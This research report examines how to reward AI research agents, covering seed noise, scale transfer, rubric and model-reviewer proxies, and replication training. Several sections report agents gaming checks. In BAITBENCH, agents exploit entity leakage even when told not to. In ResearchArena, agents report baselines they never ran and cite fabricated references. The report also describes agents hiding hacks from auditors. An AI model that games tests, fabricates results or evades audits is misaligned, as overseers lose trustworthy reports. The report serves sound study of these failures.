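Averaging n repeats of an experiment divides the noise by √n, so halving the noise takes four times the computing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the score is used. If a developer has a budget of B runs and repeats each proposal m times, the variance of a training update is proportional to (ms² + e²)/B, where s² is the variance between proposals and e² is the variance between runs of the same proposal. This is smallest when m = 1, so it is better to run many different proposals once each, unless writing a proposal costs more than running it. Repetition is more useful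 for one-off decisions, such as which recipe to adopt, because no later averaging will reduce the noise.

Changing only the seed may also miss much of the variation in results. Bouthillier and colleagues found that when a recipe was tuned only once, rerunning it with new starting values, however many times, was at best as precise as two complete repetitions with fresh tuning. When the runs also varied the data and all the other random choices, they were as precise as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. One hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repetitions.

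A developer can also demand stronger evidence before accepting a record. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes such a rule for a "speedrun" in which agents try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent must run its recipe on eight seeds that it cannot change, and the average loss must be below 3.27859. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, which implies that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013. Prime Intellect introduced its restrictions after agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the test.

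The rule makes each claim take eight times as much computing as a single run, and it delays recognition of real gains. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass under the rule. The rule also limits the error only for a single claim, so an agent that submitted 100 worthless variations with independent noise would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record. Agents can save computing by testing in stages. The stronger agents in the speedrun repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising, while weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after a single seed.

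Paired comparisons, which run both recipes on the same seeds, need even fewer runs. If the two recipes' scores have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.75 reduces the 16 runs per version to 4. In 42 of about 100 speedrun attempts, agents discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than changing the seed did, and several used this to detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. Pairing helps less when a recipe changes the network so much that the same seed no longer produces a comparable starting point.

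If a developer knows how often a pass-or-fail check is wrong, the reward can be corrected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the formula

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where R̃ is the observed reward of 0 or 1, ρ₀ is the rate of false passes and ρ₁ is the rate of false failures. With the error rates that Bouthillier and colleagues found for single runs, 10% and 75%, a pass becomes worth 6 and a failure −0.67. The average is now right, but the gap between a pass and a failure is almost seven times as wide. GRPO's advantage formula would cancel this correction anyway if the error rates were equal across a group. In research the rates are not constant, since a small improvement is easier to miss than a large one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that corrections of this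 type brought no significant improvement when the noise depended on the question.

Measuring the winner's curse itself takes fairly little compute. After choosing the best of ten runs, a developer can run the winner once more on a new seed, which adds 10% more runs and gives a score with no upward bias. Hu and Tang did the equivalent by testing the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The check works only as long as the new score isn't used for selection.

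Hu and Tang had less success improving the loop's choices. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tested reliably beat simply keeping the best score. A conventional significance test rejected so many real improvements that the final gains on the question-sorting task were 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller for the two models. Using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gains on that task by 10.5 and 6.4 points, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation and made no clear difference on school mathematics.

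A better-chosen measure can reduce noise without more computing. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 language models on 30 benchmarks, looked for tests on which differences between models are large relative to random variation. It found subsets of existing benchmarks with a higher ratio of the two than the full versions, some with fewer than half the questions. Comparing small models on these subsets also predicted more accurately which of two large models would score higher.

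## Do findings from small experiments hold at large scale?

AI companies want research agents to improve their largest models, but the rewards for training an agent have to come mostly from experiments on small ones. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. Developers often increase both in proportion, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters takes about a million times as much compute to train. No developer has enough compute to score thousands of rollouts by training models at the largest scale.

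Rewards based on experiments with small models are useful only if changes that help a small model also help a large one (scale transfer). Otherwise, the reward contains a systematic error that repeating the experiments with more random seeds will not remove.

### When scaling curves cross

As compute grows, a model's loss usually falls along a curve close to a power law:

L(C) = a · C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the compute and L is the loss above the minimum that any model could reach. The constant a is the loss at C = 1, and b determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. One unit of compute is the amount that one small experiment uses. Suppose recipe 1 has a = 2.0 and b = 0.05, and recipe 2 has a = 2.1 and b = 0.06.

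| Compute | Loss with recipe 1 | Loss with recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.100 |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.593 |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.387 |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.208 |

Recipe 1 wins the small experiment and is still slightly ahead at 100 times the compute. The curves cross at

C₀ = (a₂ / a₁)^(1 / (b₂ − b₁)) = 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 130

At 10,000 units, recipe 1 would need 2.4 times as much compute to match recipe 2. But an agent rewarded for results at one unit would learn to propose recipe 1.

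A developer could instead run both recipes at several small sizes, estimate the exponents and extrapolate, but the prediction is very sensitive to those estimates. The true difference between the exponents is 0.010. An estimate of 0.006 would put the crossing at about 3,400 units, and 0.014 would put it at about 33 units.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, on which most current language models are based. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters and estimated how quickly loss falls as compute grows, finding exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

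Small experiments would have picked the right architecture in this case. The two fitted curves cross at roughly 10¹³ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit. But they would have greatly understated the gain. The researchers estimate it at a factor of 352 for the compute budgets of 2023, even for Transformers trained with an inefficient balance of model size and data.

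Researchers have made smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Reverting four of them together, however, changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so their benefit was about the same at every size tested. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. An agent rewarded separately for each change would appear to have made much more progress than it had.

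The large-scale figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they considered made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate could be as low as 485 times or as high as 35,860 times.

Scaling laws fitted to small models have misled researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the models' small size and to leaving some parameters out of the count. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 advice wastes almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations but requires 3.7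 times as much compute as the 2022 rule at 1.3 × 10²². The advice was nearly right at the scale where it was tested, so more experiments there would not have exposed the problem.

### Changes to the architecture

The classic study of whether architectural improvements hold up is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues. They tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared set-up, at about 220 million parameters, and most brought no improvement. Scale is one possible reason, but Narang and colleagues suggest that many changes had depended on details of the code or task they were first proposed for. An agent's finding could likewise depend on details of the small experiment that produced it.

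Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two produced statistically significant gains after correcting for the number of changes tested. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two, HybridNorm, broke down on all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. HybridNorm places some of its normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, in a position known to become unstable as networks get deeper. The smaller model had 24 layers and the larger one had 28. Neither the smaller model's score nor a smooth scaling curve would have predicted the failure.

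At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, and both harmful changes that finished were still harmful. But the order of the seven changed. The best method at 1.2 billion came sixth, and the one that had ranked seventh among all the methods tested came first. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, but with only seven methods, the true correlation could be zero or moderately positive. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller model can show whether a change helps but not which change helps most. However, they trained most methods, including the baseline, only once at the larger size, so an unlucky baseline run would have made all seven changes look better than they were.

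The choice of measure also affects what a small experiment can reveal. One change, Sigmoid Attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. An agent rewarded for low loss would have treated the change as nearly harmless at any scale.

### Optimizers and their settings

An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training. The standard one is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that an alternative reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned and tested ten alternatives. They found that many of the claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in one common AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

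Some alternatives to AdamW were still better after tuning, but their advantage shrank as models grew. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that at 7 billion parameters Muon, one of the best, would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW. The ranking would then reverse, as in the worked example, but the study included no model that large.

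Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found instead that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the settings were adjusted correctly for model size. The advantage quickly disappeared with incorrect adjustments.

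Their method builds on maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates as it gets wider. In a layer with d inputs, each output is a sum of d terms, one for each input. With an optimizer like Adam, a training step changes every weight by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. These changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so they add up:

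Δh = Σⱼ Δwⱼ xⱼ ∝ η · d

If a layer becomes 16 times as wide and the learning rate stays the same, each training step changes the layer's output 16 times as much, which can make training unstable. To prevent this, maximal update parametrization (μP) makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. A developer who finds that 0.008 works best at a width of 256 would therefore use 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. This rule allows developers to tune a small model and calculate the learning rate for a large one.

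The correct rule depends on the optimizer. Muon already controls the size of its updates, so for a square layer the learning rate should stay the same at every width. Applying Adam's rule to Muon would make the rate 16 times too low in this example, so a good optimizer would appear to stop working at scale. The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still drifted at realistic widths for some optimizers, and they needed extra normalisation to correct it.

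Wen and colleagues had adjusted their settings too, by fitting a formula to the best values at smaller sizes. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. This is good evidence that fitted laws can predict settings, but they checked this only for AdamW, not its competitors. The disagreement between the two studies is also very small when measured in loss. If loss falls with an exponent of 0.05, a low estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% of the loss. Slightly wrong settings for Muon could explain that difference, though the studies also used different data and trained each model for different lengths of time.

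For an agent, this means that a correct discovery can earn a low score at large scale because nobody adjusted the settings properly.

### Choosing training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of whether findings about training data hold at larger scale. It trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. It then checked how often the better of two collections at a small size was also the better one at 1 billion parameters. Rankings at 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Since each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, a 150-million-parameter run took roughly 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

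The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size. Only the fitted laws can, in principle, predict that two collections will swap rank at a larger size, but extrapolation errors seem to have cancelled that benefit.

How well the small models predicted depended on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, tiny experiments were enough, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even models close to the full size predicted little. Coding benchmarks were useless at first because small models solved almost none of the problems. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, prediction accuracy on coding rose to about 80%. This measure did not help with mathematics.

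If an agent's reward came from such comparisons, it would be correct four times in five. Random errors would only reduce the average training signal to 60% of its true strength (0.8 − 0.2). Some of the errors probably do come from random variation between seeds, but Magnusson and colleagues also saw scaling trends cross frequently, and a real crossing gives the same wrong answer every time the comparison is repeated.

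The 80% may also be too high for a trained agent. People designed the 25 collections to be generally good, whereas an agent would search specifically for data that helps the small model. It might favour simple text that a small model can learn quickly but that does little to improve a large one. Measuring how often this happens would take a lot of compute, since the original study used about 820,000 GPU-hours.

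### How agents handle changes of scale

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods that work beyond a single experiment. Each of its 140 tasks, which cover 12 areas of machine learning, asks the agent to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function. The benchmark then tests the result in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size. The agent can edit only the relevant part of the code and cannot raise its score by making the model much larger.

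The tasks use reduced experiments where full-size ones would cost too much. To keep these informative, the researchers required each reduced experiment to reproduce the published ranking of existing methods. This is a sensible safeguard, but it can only confirm that known methods keep their order, and a new method may still behave differently at full size.

On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. A task's score is the geometric mean across its settings, so a method that fails badly in one setting scores poorly overall. The best single human method for each task averaged 42.6, less than 50 because different methods are best in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models tested on the full benchmark, with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9. Claude's first attempts averaged 28.1, so feedback from experiments helped. Claude beat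 the human average in two areas, robotics and optimization. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

One experiment let agents choose the model size for some of their runs on five tasks about pre-training language models. An agent normally got three runs at 345 million parameters. The researchers replaced the first two with an equivalent compute budget, which the agent could use to train models with 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters. That budget was enough for about 13 runs of the smallest model with the same number of tokens. Four of the five agents did worse than in the normal setup. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget.

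Lyu and colleagues attribute this to poor scientific judgment about which experiments to run. The small models may also have given misleading results, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It covered only five tasks, so the result is suggestive at best.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of training, two systems optimised against two of a task's three settings while the third was kept hidden. One system evolved a population of programs, and the other updated the model itself using the experimental results. In both cases, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while the hidden score fell. Agents that only revised their work a few times did not show this problem, and the stronger ones often narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings. Heavy optimisation against a narrow set of experiments therefore seems riskier than light use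 of the same feedback.

Agents may also fail to notice that the scale has changed. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier and then moved to one with 22 million parameters. It kept its old settings and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. Mixup, which blends training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on the first task but raised it by 0.77 on the second. The dataset also changed, from 10 image classes to 100, so model size may not explain the reversal. The case study recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

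### Which findings transfer

A change that clearly helps or clearly hurts a small model usually does the same to a model two to ten times its size. Settings such as learning rates also transfer if the developer has the right rule for adjusting them. The exact size of a gain and the ranking of similar methods transfer poorly, and training that is stable for a small model can become unstable for a larger one without warning. Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so we can infer little from it about the largest models that companies train.

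Small experiments are more useful for rejecting bad ideas than for ranking good ones. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because GRPO's advantage formula magnifies small differences between similar attempts, which are the differences least likely to hold at scale. A developer could reduce the problem by giving equal rewards to all attempts that clearly beat the baseline.

Occasional larger runs would also help, but if data grows in proportion to model size, one run with ten times the parameters takes as much compute as 100 small runs. Testing only the best of every 100 ideas at the larger size would double the compute used and provide one large-scale score per 100 attempts. It would also miss ideas like recipe 2, which lose at small scale and so never reach the larger test.

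## What can stand in for an automatic check of good research, and how do the substitutes fail?

Even if a developer could afford to run every experiment at full size and on many seeds, they would learn only whether a recipe lowered a loss or raised a benchmark score. Good research also needs a question worth asking, an experiment that answers it and a correct explanation of the result, and no program can check any of these.

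The value of a research question depends on what other researchers do with the answer and on what the team could have studied instead. An experiment's output doesn't show either, and citations record some of this only years later. Whether an experiment answers its question depends on what else could have produced the same result. A program can confirm that a new optimizer reached a lower loss than AdamW, but it can test for a badly tuned baseline only after somebody suspects one. When several explanations fit the results, a program can compare only those that somebody has thought of and turned into different predictions. A research project has no equivalent of the theorem in formal mathematics, which fixes in advance what a proof must establish.

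Programs can still check parts of a paper. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system that tests research claims, in some cases by running the original authors' code. One paper it tested stated a temperature (a numerical setting) that the released code did not use. The system had no rule for deciding whether this mattered, so it recorded the result as inconclusive. A flawed claim can also pass if nobody wrote a test for the flaw.

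Developers cannot automate the judgement of whether research is good, so they need a proxy for it. The main candidates are benchmark gains, grading rubrics, model reviewers and human peer review.

### Benchmark gains

A benchmark gain measures how much better a method does on a fixed test. It is exact and easy to compute, but an agent can often raise the score in ways that fail on new data.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three small prediction tasks that each contain such a shortcut. In one, every sample belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

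y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

The first term depends on the sample's features x, so an agent can learn to predict it for any entity. The offset bₑ is a random number specific to entity e. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can score very well on the public test by looking up each entity's average in the training data, but this doesn't help on a hidden test with new entities.

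Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had those two models judge all the solutions. On average, the judges classified 57.1% as reward hacking. A third judge, from a model family none of the agents used, classified 59.5% that way. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task and 16.3% on a task with random labels, where an honest agent would report that there was nothing to learn.

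In half the runs, the instructions asked only for a better public score, so they arguably called for the shortcut. In the other half, the instructions explicitly ruled out leakage and similar shortcuts, but the hacking rate was only slightly lower, at 54.0% instead of 60.2%. In the runs that both original judges counted as hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

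These agents were not being trained, but training them with GRPO would reinforce the shortcut. If five of eight attempts take the shortcut and score 1, and the other three are honest and score 0, each shortcut attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each honest attempt gets −1.29.

Reward hacking can also come from the design of the system around the model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. Neither trained on test data, but both used test results to decide which experiments to report, favouring those with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. This is the winner's curse again, and a reader of the finished paper would see only the winning experiment.

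### Grading rubrics

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria. A judge model marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. A rubric for a research paper might include one criterion for comparing the method with a recent baseline and another for reporting results from several random seeds.

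Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models regrade its answers. With a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them.

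Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly cannot correct for what the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with the better judge, frontier models grading by the rubrics preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Frontier models grading without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

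The same is probably true of research, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it. An agent could add a limitations section and several pages of statistics without making its experiment more informative. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related problem, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances. A research agent might earn such credit by merely claiming to have ruled out data leakage.

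### Model reviewers

A model can review a finished paper and score it as a conference referee would. The AI Scientist, a system developed by the company Sakana AI with academic partners, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes a paper. It then uses a model to write five reviews of the paper and combines them into one decision.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares its automated reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. The reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025. The human figure is also 66%, from an experiment at another conference,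 NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

The model reviewer and human reviewers had similar averages but made opposite errors. On the 2025 papers, the model reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. For human reviewers, the figures were 17% and 52%.

False acceptances matter more when most papers are poor, as they would be early in training. If an agent wrote 100 papers and 5 deserved acceptance, a model reviewer with these error rates would accept about 4 of the good papers and 49 of the bad ones, so only 8% of the rewarded papers would be good. Human reviewers would accept about 2 good papers and 16 bad ones, so 13% of the papers they rewarded would be good.

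Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers, chosen by people from a larger set, to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model reviewer's scores hold up when the underlying work is inspected. In ResearchArena, the paper's set-up, three agents wrote 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. A model reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers also inspected all the papers.

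| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher than the average human submission to ICLR, at 5.42. But the Stanford reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. On average, it gave accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points more from human reviewers. After the inspection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

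The drop in scores is hard to interpret by itself, because the agents did not review any human papers in the same way. The mismatches are firmer evidence, since each reported number can be checked against the output file. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines that it had never run, and it finished in 4.1 hours on average, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. If the manuscript score were the reward, training would favour inventing results, because that is faster than running experiments and does not lower the score.

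Model reviewers also seem weak at judging qualities that programs cannot check. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that their reviews concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do.

### Human peer review

Human reviewers often disagree about which papers are good. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers and made opposite decisions on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but they had only 3 in common.

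More careful reading might not help much. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, so human review contains a real signal. Random disagreement would average out over many rollouts, as seed noise does, but shared preferences would not. If most reviewers like polished prose or fashionable topics, the committees will agree with each other, and an agent in training will learn to write polished papers on fashionable topics.

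Human review is also expensive. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, paid experts $50 per review, and each review took about 52 minutes. At that rate, getting four reviews for each of 800 attempts would cost $160,000 and take about 2,800 hours for a single training update. A developer who pays for human judgement might also get AI output instead. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a *Nature* news report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

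### Rating ideas before anyone tests them

A developer could have experts rate proposals instead of running the experiments. Si and colleagues tested how well such ratings match reviews of the finished projects. They started with research ideas about language models that experts had already rated, some from human experts and some from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each, which took 103 hours on average. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

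| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on every measure when experts rated the proposals, but they lost that lead once the projects were finished. Their larger drop in scores was statistically significant, but their final deficit, with only 43 projects, was not. Experts who rated the proposals often assumed the method would work, while those who saw the finished projects noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and small gains.

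Six of the AI proposals called for people to evaluate a model's outputs, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

An agent rewarded for proposal ratings would learn to write proposals that raters like, whether or not the research turns out well. Among the AI ideas, excitement before the experiment was moderately negatively correlated with excitement afterwards, though the sample was small. The ideas covered only prompting techniques and came from a model that is now old. Newer models may have better ideas, but that would not by itself make proposals easier to judge.

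Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict which ideas will work, then using its predictions as a reward. An agent could exploit the predictor's errors, as it could with predicted experiment scores.

### What better checks can fix

Training against an imperfect check can still improve a model. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, their model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose until step 200 and then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the whole gain. With the better judge, the score was still rising when training ended. But HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward content, so it probably overstates the improvement.

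Developers can make a check harder to exploit by changing it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never optimises against the same rubric twice. *MetaRubric*'s method revises the criteria in response to the model's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

Combining checks helps most when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each accept half of bad papers and their errors are independent, only a quarter of bad papers get past both. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. Adding a second language model as a judge may therefore help much less than this calculation suggests.

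There is better evidence for auditing the work behind a paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of methodological flaw in AI-generated research. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fine-tune language models, uses a second agent to check whether their code trains on test data. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) adds preventive measures, such as evaluation scripts that the agent cannot change.

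An auditor with that level of accuracy needs a heavy penalty behind it. Suppose that a hacked attempt scores 1, an honest one scores 0.4, and the developer audits a quarter of all attempts. The auditor catches 75% of the hacks it examines but also wrongly accuses 25% of the honest attempts, and every accused attempt scores −P. The average rewards are then

hacked: 0.8125 − 0.1875P

honest: 0.375 − 0.0625P

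Honesty yields more reward than hacking only if the penalty P is greater than 3.5, almost nine times the reward for an honest attempt. Penalties this large make the reward noisier, and they may teach the agent to hide its hacks from the auditor instead of giving them up.

Audits can show whether an agent did the work it reported, but not whether the work was worth doing. In ResearchArena, Codex had by far the fewest mismatches and fabricated references. It also planned only 5.7 experiments per project, about half as many as Claude Code, and often described its papers as pilot studies. An agent trained to pass audits could learn to attempt little and report it accurately.

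## What happens when agents are trained on the checkable parts of research?

No automatic check covers a whole research project, so developers train agents on the parts that have some kind of check. Researchers have built training tasks from at least four such parts: reproducing a published result, improving a metric in a fixed time, predicting which of two methods will win, and writing a plan that meets a rubric. They hope this training will also make models better at research as a whole.

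### Reproducing a published figure

Replication is easier to judge than original research because the published paper contains a result to compare against. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks made from 100 papers and used to train Faraday, an agent developed at the AI company Inherent. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to run an experiment that reproduces the figure. The original experiment is often too large for that, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

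Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that decides what to run and can delegate the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before Faraday trains on a task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for it without seeing the missing figure. Faraday then makes eight attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 spends 10 minutes on each attempt and can read the code and logs, look at the original figure, and rerun the programs. It scores five things from 0 to 1: how closely the figures match, how well the result supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The reward is the average score over three separate judgings.

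The judge also estimates how much each turn of the attempt contributed to the result. Each token in turn k gets uₖA in place of GRPO's uniform advantage A, with the weights scaled so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn k. The weights move credit between turns without changing the total. If an attempt has two equally long turns with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first affects the model three times as much as the second.

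Each update used 80 attempts, and training lasted at least 461 updates. Seven attempts can share a GPU, so the experiments would have needed only about 5,300 GPU-hours even if every attempt had taken the full hour. That figure excludes the judging and the computing for the models themselves.

Faraday was trained on machine learning papers and tested on 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, and its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. It beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. Before training, the same model with the same access to Codex did worse than every other agent tested, so Codex doesn't explain the gain.

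Some of the differences look like better scientific practice. In one task, a neural network failed to learn a rhythm, and Codex tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network properly. In another task, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread of the results, while GPT-5.5's best attempt used one seed.

The same judge supplied the reward and the test scores, so the result depends on how well the judge reflects expert opinion. Falck and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. τ was 0.19 between the judge and human experts, 0.30 between two experts, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. Without ties, a τ of 0.19 means the two rankings agree on about 60% of pairs, and 0.66 means 83%. If experts are the standard, the judge is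 therefore much more consistent than accurate. Agreement may be higher on typical tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most.

Experts also examined 41 of Faraday's attempts that the judge had rated far above those of Claude and GPT-5.5, and they preferred Faraday's work to both of the others' in 29 cases. This supports many of the judge's strongest preferences, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday's work on average.

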